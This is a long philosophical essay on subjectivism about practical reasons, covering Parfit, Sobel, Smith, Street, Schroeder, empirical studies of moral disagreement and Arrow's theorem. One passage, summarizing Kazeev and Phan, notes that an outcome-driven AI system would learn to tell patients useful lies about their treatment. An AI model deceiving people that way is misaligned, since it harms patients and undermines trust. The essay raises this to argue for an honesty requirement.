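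Parfit defines agony as having a sensation that one intensely dislikes, so someone in agony now already has an attitude against it. He therefore needs the agony to be in the future. Sidgwick described future pain as "foreseen but not fore felt". Sobel thinks an accurate impression of what the pain will be like would usually make people want to avoid it, but he grants it might leave someone unmoved.

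Sobel rejects the second premise instead. When the agony comes, the man will want it to stop, and Sobel sees no reason why a subjectivist should ignore this. He proposes the *Reasons Transfer Principle*: if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring that about. A hiker who isn't thirsty has a reason to pack water, because she will want it at the top. The principle requires people to take account of what they will want, without prescribing what they should want.

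If future desires count, past ones might seem to count too. A five-year-old may want to ride a fire engine when he is fifty, but this hardly gives him a reason to do so at fifty if he lost interest long ago. Sobel replies that his principle only extends a person's later reasons back to earlier times. If the man has no reason to ride a fire engine at fifty, the principle gives him none at five.

Cases in which someone will become a worse person are harder. If a woman learns that in ten years she will enjoy torturing people, the principle seems to give her a reason to start collecting instruments of torture now. Sobel admits that cases like this need more discussion. He could exclude future desires that conflict with a person's present values, but then a man who despised the person he was going to become might have no reason to spare himself future agony.

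Sobel suspects that Parfit counts only present desires because he is thinking of Bernard Williams's view. Williams held that a reason must be able to move the agent after sound deliberation, and a desire that someone doesn't have yet can't explain what he does today. Sobel thinks subjectivists should drop this requirement, since an ideal advisor may want someone to look up a fact that the advisor already knows and the person has no wish to learn. If Parfit insists that the resulting theory is no longer subjectivist, Sobel is happy to give up the label. On that theory, all reasons would still ultimately come from concerns that people have no reason to have.

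### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Parfit had described a stranger case in *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about pain in the normal way, even pain he is feeling on a Tuesday, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and has made no mistake about the facts, yet his preference seems irrational.

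Michael Smith replied that the man's desires are less coherent and unified than those of someone who wants to avoid all future agony, because they draw an arbitrary line. Parfit answered that the line is arbitrary only because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less, whereas its being milder is. Subjectivists reject such claims about what is worth caring about. Parfit seems right that coherence alone won't settle the matter, since someone who enjoys fish only on Fridays has equally patchy tastes and nobody calls him irrational. Sobel's principle gives subjectivists a better reply, because on Tuesday the man will want the pain to stop.

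Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her argument. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he works against himself. On Monday he arranges to suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. Street thinks a different man, whom she calls Indy, is less obviously irrational. Indy doesn't mind Tuesday pains even while he has them. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes as detached from pain every Tuesday as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer.

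Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Chappell then offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would cause intense suffering, and would make him believe it was Wednesday if necessary to stop him from detaching himself. The Wednesday session would cause only moderate suffering. Indy does care about suffering on a Tuesday if he chooses Wednesday, and he no longer looks reasonable if he chooses Tuesday.

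This is a good objection to using Indy to make Parfit's man look sane. But Street could accept that Indy would choose Tuesday and say that his choice only looks unreasonable to people with different values. She is willing to say something similar about a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to torture people. Sobel doesn't have to go so far, because whatever Indy thinks about Tuesdays beforehand, he will hate what he feels in the machine, and this gives him a reason to choose Wednesday.

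Parfit's cases therefore count against theories that rely only on present desires, but not against a theory like Sobel's. Parfit also objects more generally that subjective theories are "built on sand" because they rest on desires we have no reason to have. But he also holds that our dislike of a sensation gives us a reason to avoid it, even though we have no reason to like or dislike particular sensations. He replies that disliking isn't desiring, since we can want something in the future but can only dislike a sensation while we are having it. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why a dislike we have no reason for can give us reasons when a desire we have no reason for can't. In *Pain for Objectivists* (2005), Sobel argues that nobody has given a plausible account of reasons of taste that doesn't rest on desires. If someone has a reason to order coffee ice cream just because she likes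 it, not every reason needs the kind of authority Korsgaard asks for.

Subjectivism may be easier to attack for the reasons it grants than for those it leaves out. In another post, *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), Chappell points out that Parfit's argument would also refute nihilists, who think that nobody has a reason to do anything. He recommends a more modest argument, in which a man called Bob wonders whether to torture a puppy. If torturing it would best satisfy his desires, now and later, subjectivism implies that he ought to do it. Counting Bob's future desires doesn't avoid this implication if he will never regret the torture. Someone can find the implication incredible without being sure whether anything gives everyone a reason.

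Thomas Nagel suggested in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that any good argument for taking account of one's own future concerns might equally support taking account of other people's. If Bob has a reason to prevent pain that he doesn't care about now, because he will mind it later, why doesn't he have a reason to prevent the pain that the puppy will mind when it is tortured? Sobel answers that a person is one being who lasts through time, so Bob's later concerns are his own and other creatures' concerns aren't. But Nagel can agree about whose concerns they are and still ask why only Bob's own concerns can give him reasons.

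## Whether agents with different goals would reach the same morality

Even if only Bob's own concerns can give him reasons, he has a reason to leave the puppy alone if he would care about it once he was thinking clearly. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that something like this is true of everyone, because fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever they wanted to begin with. He therefore rejects the third of the three conflicting claims.

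### Smith's case for convergence

Smith holds that people have reason to do what a fully rational version of themselves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. This version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making its desires more coherent and unified. Suppose a woman wants to help a sick neighbour, a colleague whose house has flooded and a stranger with a flat tyre. She might come to want to help people in trouble generally, because that desire makes sense of the others. She may then want to help people she had never thought about. Smith thinks reasoning can create and destroy ultimate desires in this way, not just desires for the means to satisfy them.

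He counts people's tastes among their circumstances, so fully rational people could want different drinks and still agree that wine lovers should drink wine and beer lovers should drink beer. But they would also have to agree on what someone with a taste for cruelty should do about that taste.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, separates two claims in Smith's book. One is that claims about normative reasons are true only if the desires of fully rational creatures would converge. The other is that we have grounds for some confidence that they would.

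Smith bases the first claim on how people argue. If a vegetarian says there is a reason not to eat meat and a farmer denies it, they seem to contradict each other. If each meant only "a reason given the desires I started with", both could be right. Smith adds that a person's starting desires would be an accident, which seems a poor justification for anything. He supports the second claim by pointing out that moral argument does change minds, and that people now agree on matters, such as slavery, that once divided them. Where disagreement persists, he often blames obstacles to free reasoning, such as deference to religious authority.

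Sobel argues that Smith adequately justifies neither claim. Nothing in Smith's idealisation clearly makes desires converge. True beliefs about suffering don't by themselves make anyone want to relieve it. Coherence doesn't clearly help either. A man who has helped one clansman after another could unify his desires into a wish to help his clan, which is as coherent as a wish to help everybody. Smith could call the boundary arbitrary, as he did with Tuesdays, but the clansman thinks it marks a real reason to care more about some people.

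If reasons require convergence, as Smith's first claim holds, a single fully rational person who disagreed would deprive everyone else of their reasons too. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this demand for unanimity makes Smith's view vulnerable to Harman's example of the clear-headed professional criminal. Smith replied that the criminal is arrogant because he sticks to his opinion when almost everyone disagrees with him. But a modest criminal could listen to every argument, check his own reasoning twice and still want the money. Being outnumbered is also weak evidence of a mistake about what to care about, since early opponents of slavery were right despite being in the minority.

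In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks his book *The Moral Problem* was wrong about how reason can criticise ultimate desires, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

### A coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard described the hardest case for convergence in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999). He imagines an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who aims to make other people suffer. This Caligula has the facts right, including exactly what his victims feel, and a more vivid impression of their pain would only add to his enjoyment. He would lose no friend's good opinion by torturing them, and the torture doesn't interfere with any of his other projects.

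Real sadists are rarely like this. Most of them love somebody or want people to admire them, and a critic can argue from those concerns. But Smith's thesis covers every possible rational agent, so one possible Caligula would refute it. Smith would have to find a hidden incoherence in Caligula's desires, or say that full rationality requires caring about the right things. If he said the latter, he would no longer be deriving reasons from desires.

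Sharon Street accepts that Caligula is possible and concludes that he has conclusive reason to torture people. According to her theory in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one survives testing against everything else that person takes to be a reason. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) explains the theory with her example of two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. If both come across a plant that, unknown to them, is poisonous, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to do so. Neither is wrong to value what it does, because it has no other value by which to judge.

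Creatures with more values can make mistakes in two ways. They can be wrong about the facts, like an organism that thinks the plant is food, or hold a value that conflicts with the rest of what they value. Street doesn't want to assume any norms when testing for such conflicts, so she takes the rules from what it is to value something. One rule is that valuing an end involves seeing a reason to take the necessary means to it. On Street's view, the father who saw no reason to take the train to his daughter's graduation didn't really value attending it.

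People's reasons do overlap a great deal, which Street attributes to a shared human nature and similar circumstances. She calls her position *Humean constructivism*, in contrast to Kantian constructivism, which holds that every valuer is committed to the same moral conclusions. Her view doesn't require anyone to tolerate Caligula, since people who value their neighbours' lives have excellent reasons to stop him.

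Street thinks evolution counts against the alternative, that some things are valuable whatever anyone values. Guardo sets out Street's argument as a dilemma in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. If it did so without regard to independent truths about value, our values would match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. The other possibility is that our ancestors survived because they could detect such truths, but this is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one explains our values better. Ancestors who looked after their children left more descendants, whether or not looking after children had any value of its own.

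### Trouble for Street

Greif objects that Street's theory is a form of relativism, on which what is true about reasons varies from one individual to the next. Street could accept this, since she never claimed that Caligula and his victims have the same reasons. Greif also raises a stronger objection. Suppose Joe enjoys smoking but cares more about his health. Street says his more deeply held value should take priority because it is more truly his. But if he lights a cigarette anyway, he is still valuing something, though perhaps foolishly. The rule that more deeply held values take priority therefore isn't part of what valuing is, and Street seems to have assumed a norm after all.

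*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone at a café who judges, with equal and modest conviction, that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also the reverse. On Street's view, people can't really make two judgements that contradict each other so openly, so neither counts and neither creates a reason. She then has no reason to choose either dish, though both are cheap and nourishing. Such confusion must be rare, but the case illustrates how much the theory depends on people's judgements, which have to be the source of all reasons.

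Street allowed one exception to her claim that reasons depend on contingent starting points. She held that every possible valuer is committed to constructivism, because the argument from evolution would persuade any of them. Guardo replies that the argument relies on standards for belief, such as preferring simpler scientific explanations. Because Street also thinks that reasons for belief depend on what the believer values, someone who valued those standards less could reject the argument without making a mistake, given her own values. If Guardo is right, Street's theory implies that there is nothing about reasons that every possible agent must accept.

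Walden (2018) argues in *Practical Reason Not as Such* that Street and the Kantians both overlook part of what makes people act. In Walden's example, Igor lives in a society with a strict code of honour, and someone insults him. From his own point of view, Igor surely has a reason to challenge the man to a duel. But Street's rule covers only necessary means, and a duel isn't strictly necessary, because Igor could instead humiliate the man with a clever prank or persuade his neighbours that real honour means respect for the law.

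Walden's solution is that Igor has absorbed his society's code so thoroughly that he never seriously considers pranks or speeches. The code works more like the grammar of his language than like a goal, since grammar determines how he can say things but not what he says. Within the options the code leaves him, the duel is necessary. His body limits his options in a similar way. When he wants tea, he doesn't consider moving the cup with his mind. Walden argues that such features, though contingent, help determine what reasons a person has.

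A society could likewise bring people up to see a wallet on a table as someone's property, and to keep promises by default. If petty theft never occurs to them as an option, Walden thinks they have no reason to commit it. This is a plausible account of how ordinary decency works, and it doesn't require everyone to care strongly about strangers. But as Walden admits, a professional burglar can train himself to see the wallet differently. The account also gives Igor a reason to shoot a man over an insult. Walden expects deep psychological differences between cultures to bring equally deep differences in reasons, so this third way between Kant and Hume counts against convergence.

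### Shared reasons from different desires

On Mark Schroeder's account, agents who want different things can still have the same reasons. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he proposes that a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps explain why the act would promote something they desire. An act promotes something if it makes that thing at all more likely. A woman who wants only a new pair of shoes therefore has some reason to avoid false beliefs on almost any subject, since a mistake about the buses or the weather might keep her from the shop. Almost any other desire would give her the same reason. Schroeder hopes that moral reasons are like this, so that a person would still have them after nearly any change in what they want.

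A theory that counts so many things as reasons implies some very odd ones. Schroeder accepts that the large amount of iron in your car is a reason for you to eat it. He says this sounds false only because the reason is so weak that nobody would bother to mention it. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* credits the same reply to Joseph Raz and applies it to a hungry person's reason to end his hunger by killing himself.

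The reply may well be right, but it makes it less impressive that Schroeder can find a moral reason for Caligula. If sparing a prisoner today would leave him fitter for torture tomorrow, Caligula has a reason to spare him, but not the kind of reason that a defence of morality needs. Schroeder denies that a reason is only as strong as the desire behind it. He thinks its weight depends on how much weight people have reason to give it when they deliberate, and he counts only reasons shared by everyone who deliberates. On this view a weak desire can support a strong reason, but Schroeder still has to show that the shared reasons favour sparing the prisoner. Anyone who deliberates has a use for true beliefs, but it is less clear that they all have a use for mercy.

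Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), starts from the fact that people value their own ends. Suppose a woman spends her weekends restoring an old motorbike. The world doesn't need another motorbike, so her best reason for thinking the work worth doing may be that it matters to her. In giving that reason, she treats herself as someone whose concerns make things worth doing. Other people's ends matter to them in the same way, and she can point to nothing about herself that explains why she matters and they don't. Markovits concludes that she must value other people too if her commitments are to be coherent. Korsgaard based this step on the claim that reasons are public, rather than on coherence.

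The argument fits many hobbies, but Caligula may think torture is worth doing because of what it does to the victim, not because it matters to him. Or he may say that it is worth doing *for him*, and accept that stopping him is worth doing for everyone else. Markovits can call this attitude arbitrary, but Caligula treats everyone alike in one respect, since he expects them all to pursue their own ends. Walden has a similar doubt about Igor, whose values may already be as systematic as anyone could require.

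### The same means

People with different goals often need the same things to achieve them. Rawls called some of these *primary goods*, including liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that developers should hold AI systems to fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt the systems to local values only within those limits. Almost any set of goals requires these four qualities, so the standards offer "an objectivity of means, not of ends".

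But needing the same things can set people against each other. In Kant's example, King Francis I declared himself in perfect agreement with Emperor Charles V because both wanted Milan, and the two fought several wars over it. Even when people can share a means, its usefulness to all of them doesn't settle how they should treat one another. An accurate map of the woods is as useful to slave-catchers as to the people they are hunting. Nearly everyone also benefits from other people's honesty, but a knave can value that as highly as anyone does without being honest himself.

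Kazeev and Phan see part of this problem. They note that an AI system that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies, such as overstating a treatment's prospects so that patients keep taking it. They therefore require the system to be honest whatever the results, and accept that idealised people might not have chosen this requirement. Rawls also needed more than primary goods, so he required his imagined choosers to forget who they were. Without some such device, or a bargain like Gauthier's, wanting the same things only gives people reason to compete for them.

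### Whether disagreement survives the facts

Smith also appealed to how real people argue, so evidence about them is relevant to his second claim. Comparing people who agree on the facts is a better test than surveys that only record conflicting values, which don't help much. For example, Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, but some of them might change their minds if they knew more about its effects.

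Richard Brandt attempted this in the fieldwork for *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds and played with them on a string, so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and Brandt's informants said that nobody objected. He looked for a factual belief that would explain why he objected and they didn't, but the Hopi he spoke to didn't think that birds felt less pain than he supposed or that they would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the difference was one of basic attitude. Michele Moody-Adams later questioned whether an outsider could be sure that he and his informants understood the situation in the same way, which is a fair doubt about any single field study. The Hopi may also have known that the birds suffered without often picturing it, and Smith's idealisation is supposed to correct that.

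John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), add evidence about honour in the United States. Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues (1996) had an accomplice bump into white male students at the University of Michigan and call them "asshole". Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners. In another version, students met a very large man walking towards them down a narrow corridor. Southerners stepped aside at about nine feet if they hadn't been insulted and at about three feet if they had. Northerners stepped aside at around six feet whether or not they had been insulted.

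These results measure temper more directly than moral opinion. In a later study that comes closer to measuring opinion, Cohen and Nisbett sent hundreds of companies a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight after the man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Companies in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but were no more sympathetic to an applicant who had stolen cars. Everyone read the same story, so Doris and Plakias doubt that factual disagreement explains the difference. But southerners may have believed that a man who lets such an insult pass will suffer for it later, which could be true where the law is weak.

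More recent studies also gave everyone the same facts. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) told 322 people in ten societies stories about offences such as theft and poisoning, and varied whether the offender had acted deliberately. This greatly affected how badly people in Los Angeles judged him, but made very little difference on Yasawa Island in Fiji. This looks like a disagreement about morality itself, but Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that it could shift. Yasawans usually avoid speculating about other people's minds, but after being prompted to think about thoughts rather than actions, they judged failed attempts to do harm more severely than accidents.

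Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) put three versions of the trolley problem to 70,000 people in 42 countries. About 81% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 51% would push a man in front of it to save the five. The order of approval was the same in every country, but the size of the gap varied. So people in very different societies share some patterns of judgement, as both Smith and Street would expect. Within each country, though, many people gave opposite answers to the same question.

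Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students at an American university to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Meat fell from 52% to 45% of the meat group's campus food purchases and stayed at 52% of the charity group's. This is a surprisingly large effect for one reading and a fifty-minute class, and it should encourage Smith. Yet more than half of the students who had considered the same arguments still didn't accept the conclusion. Nobody knows what they would think after many more classes, so convergence among human beings is an open question, but the evidence gives little support to the unanimity that Smith's theory needs.

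### If the advisors disagree

Matthew Adler, in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), considers what the moral facts would be if they depended on a group of ideal advisors who disagreed. This turns a question in moral philosophy into one about voting. Suppose three advisors rank three uses for a hospital's money:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advisor 1** | Infant clinic | Cancer ward | Hospice |
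| **Advisor 2** | Cancer ward | Hospice | Infant clinic |
| **Advisor 3** | Hospice | Infant clinic | Cancer ward |

Two of the three prefer the clinic to the ward, two prefer the ward to the hospice, and two prefer the hospice to the clinic. If "morally better" meant "preferred by most advisors", each option would be morally better than one of the others and worse than the other. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option must rank higher. The ranking of two options must not depend on what people think of a third. And no one person's preferences may always prevail.

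A theorist could respond that an option is better only if all the advisors prefer it. In the hospital case, no option would then be better than any other, which may be the right answer. But if the advisors include a fully informed Caligula who likes torture, then not torturing people would be no better than torturing them. The theorist could exclude him, but would need a moral reason, and the advisors were supposed to supply the moral reasons.

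In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Lukas Gloor doesn't expect agreement and doesn't think morality needs it. Gloor defines a *life goal* as something a person wants for its own sake and pursues strategically in every part of life. A doctor who works hard to save patients but never thinks about saving lives outside the hospital has only what Gloor calls a life plan. People choose life goals much as they choose between skiing and staying home for a weekend. They picture each future and decide which considerations matter as they go, coming to see the cold as good training if they choose skiing or the warmth as well-earned rest if they stay in. People with different temperaments and histories will choose differently, and Gloor sees no reason to think only one of them can be right.

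Gloor also doubts that everyone who wanted to do good impartially would be aiming at the same thing. Railton's criterion of rightness counts everyone's good equally, but that doesn't settle whether to create new happy people, or whether to help someone achieve a goal that will make her miserable. Two careful people could answer these questions differently and both have a defensible idea of altruism. Some aims, such as putting cheese on the moon, are still plainly not altruistic.

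On this view, a large part of morality concerns how to treat people whose goals differ from one's own. Gloor points out that being a Democrat doesn't commit anyone to poisoning Republicans' tea. A person can care deeply about a cause and still respect a process that gives other people's causes a chance. People who accept that goals differ also can't excuse overriding everyone else's by claiming that their own goal is the one true morality. This is a good argument for tolerance among people who already want to live together on decent terms. But Caligula can't pursue his life goal without thwarting other people's. Gloor would call him antisocial, and Caligula could agree and still see no reason to stop.
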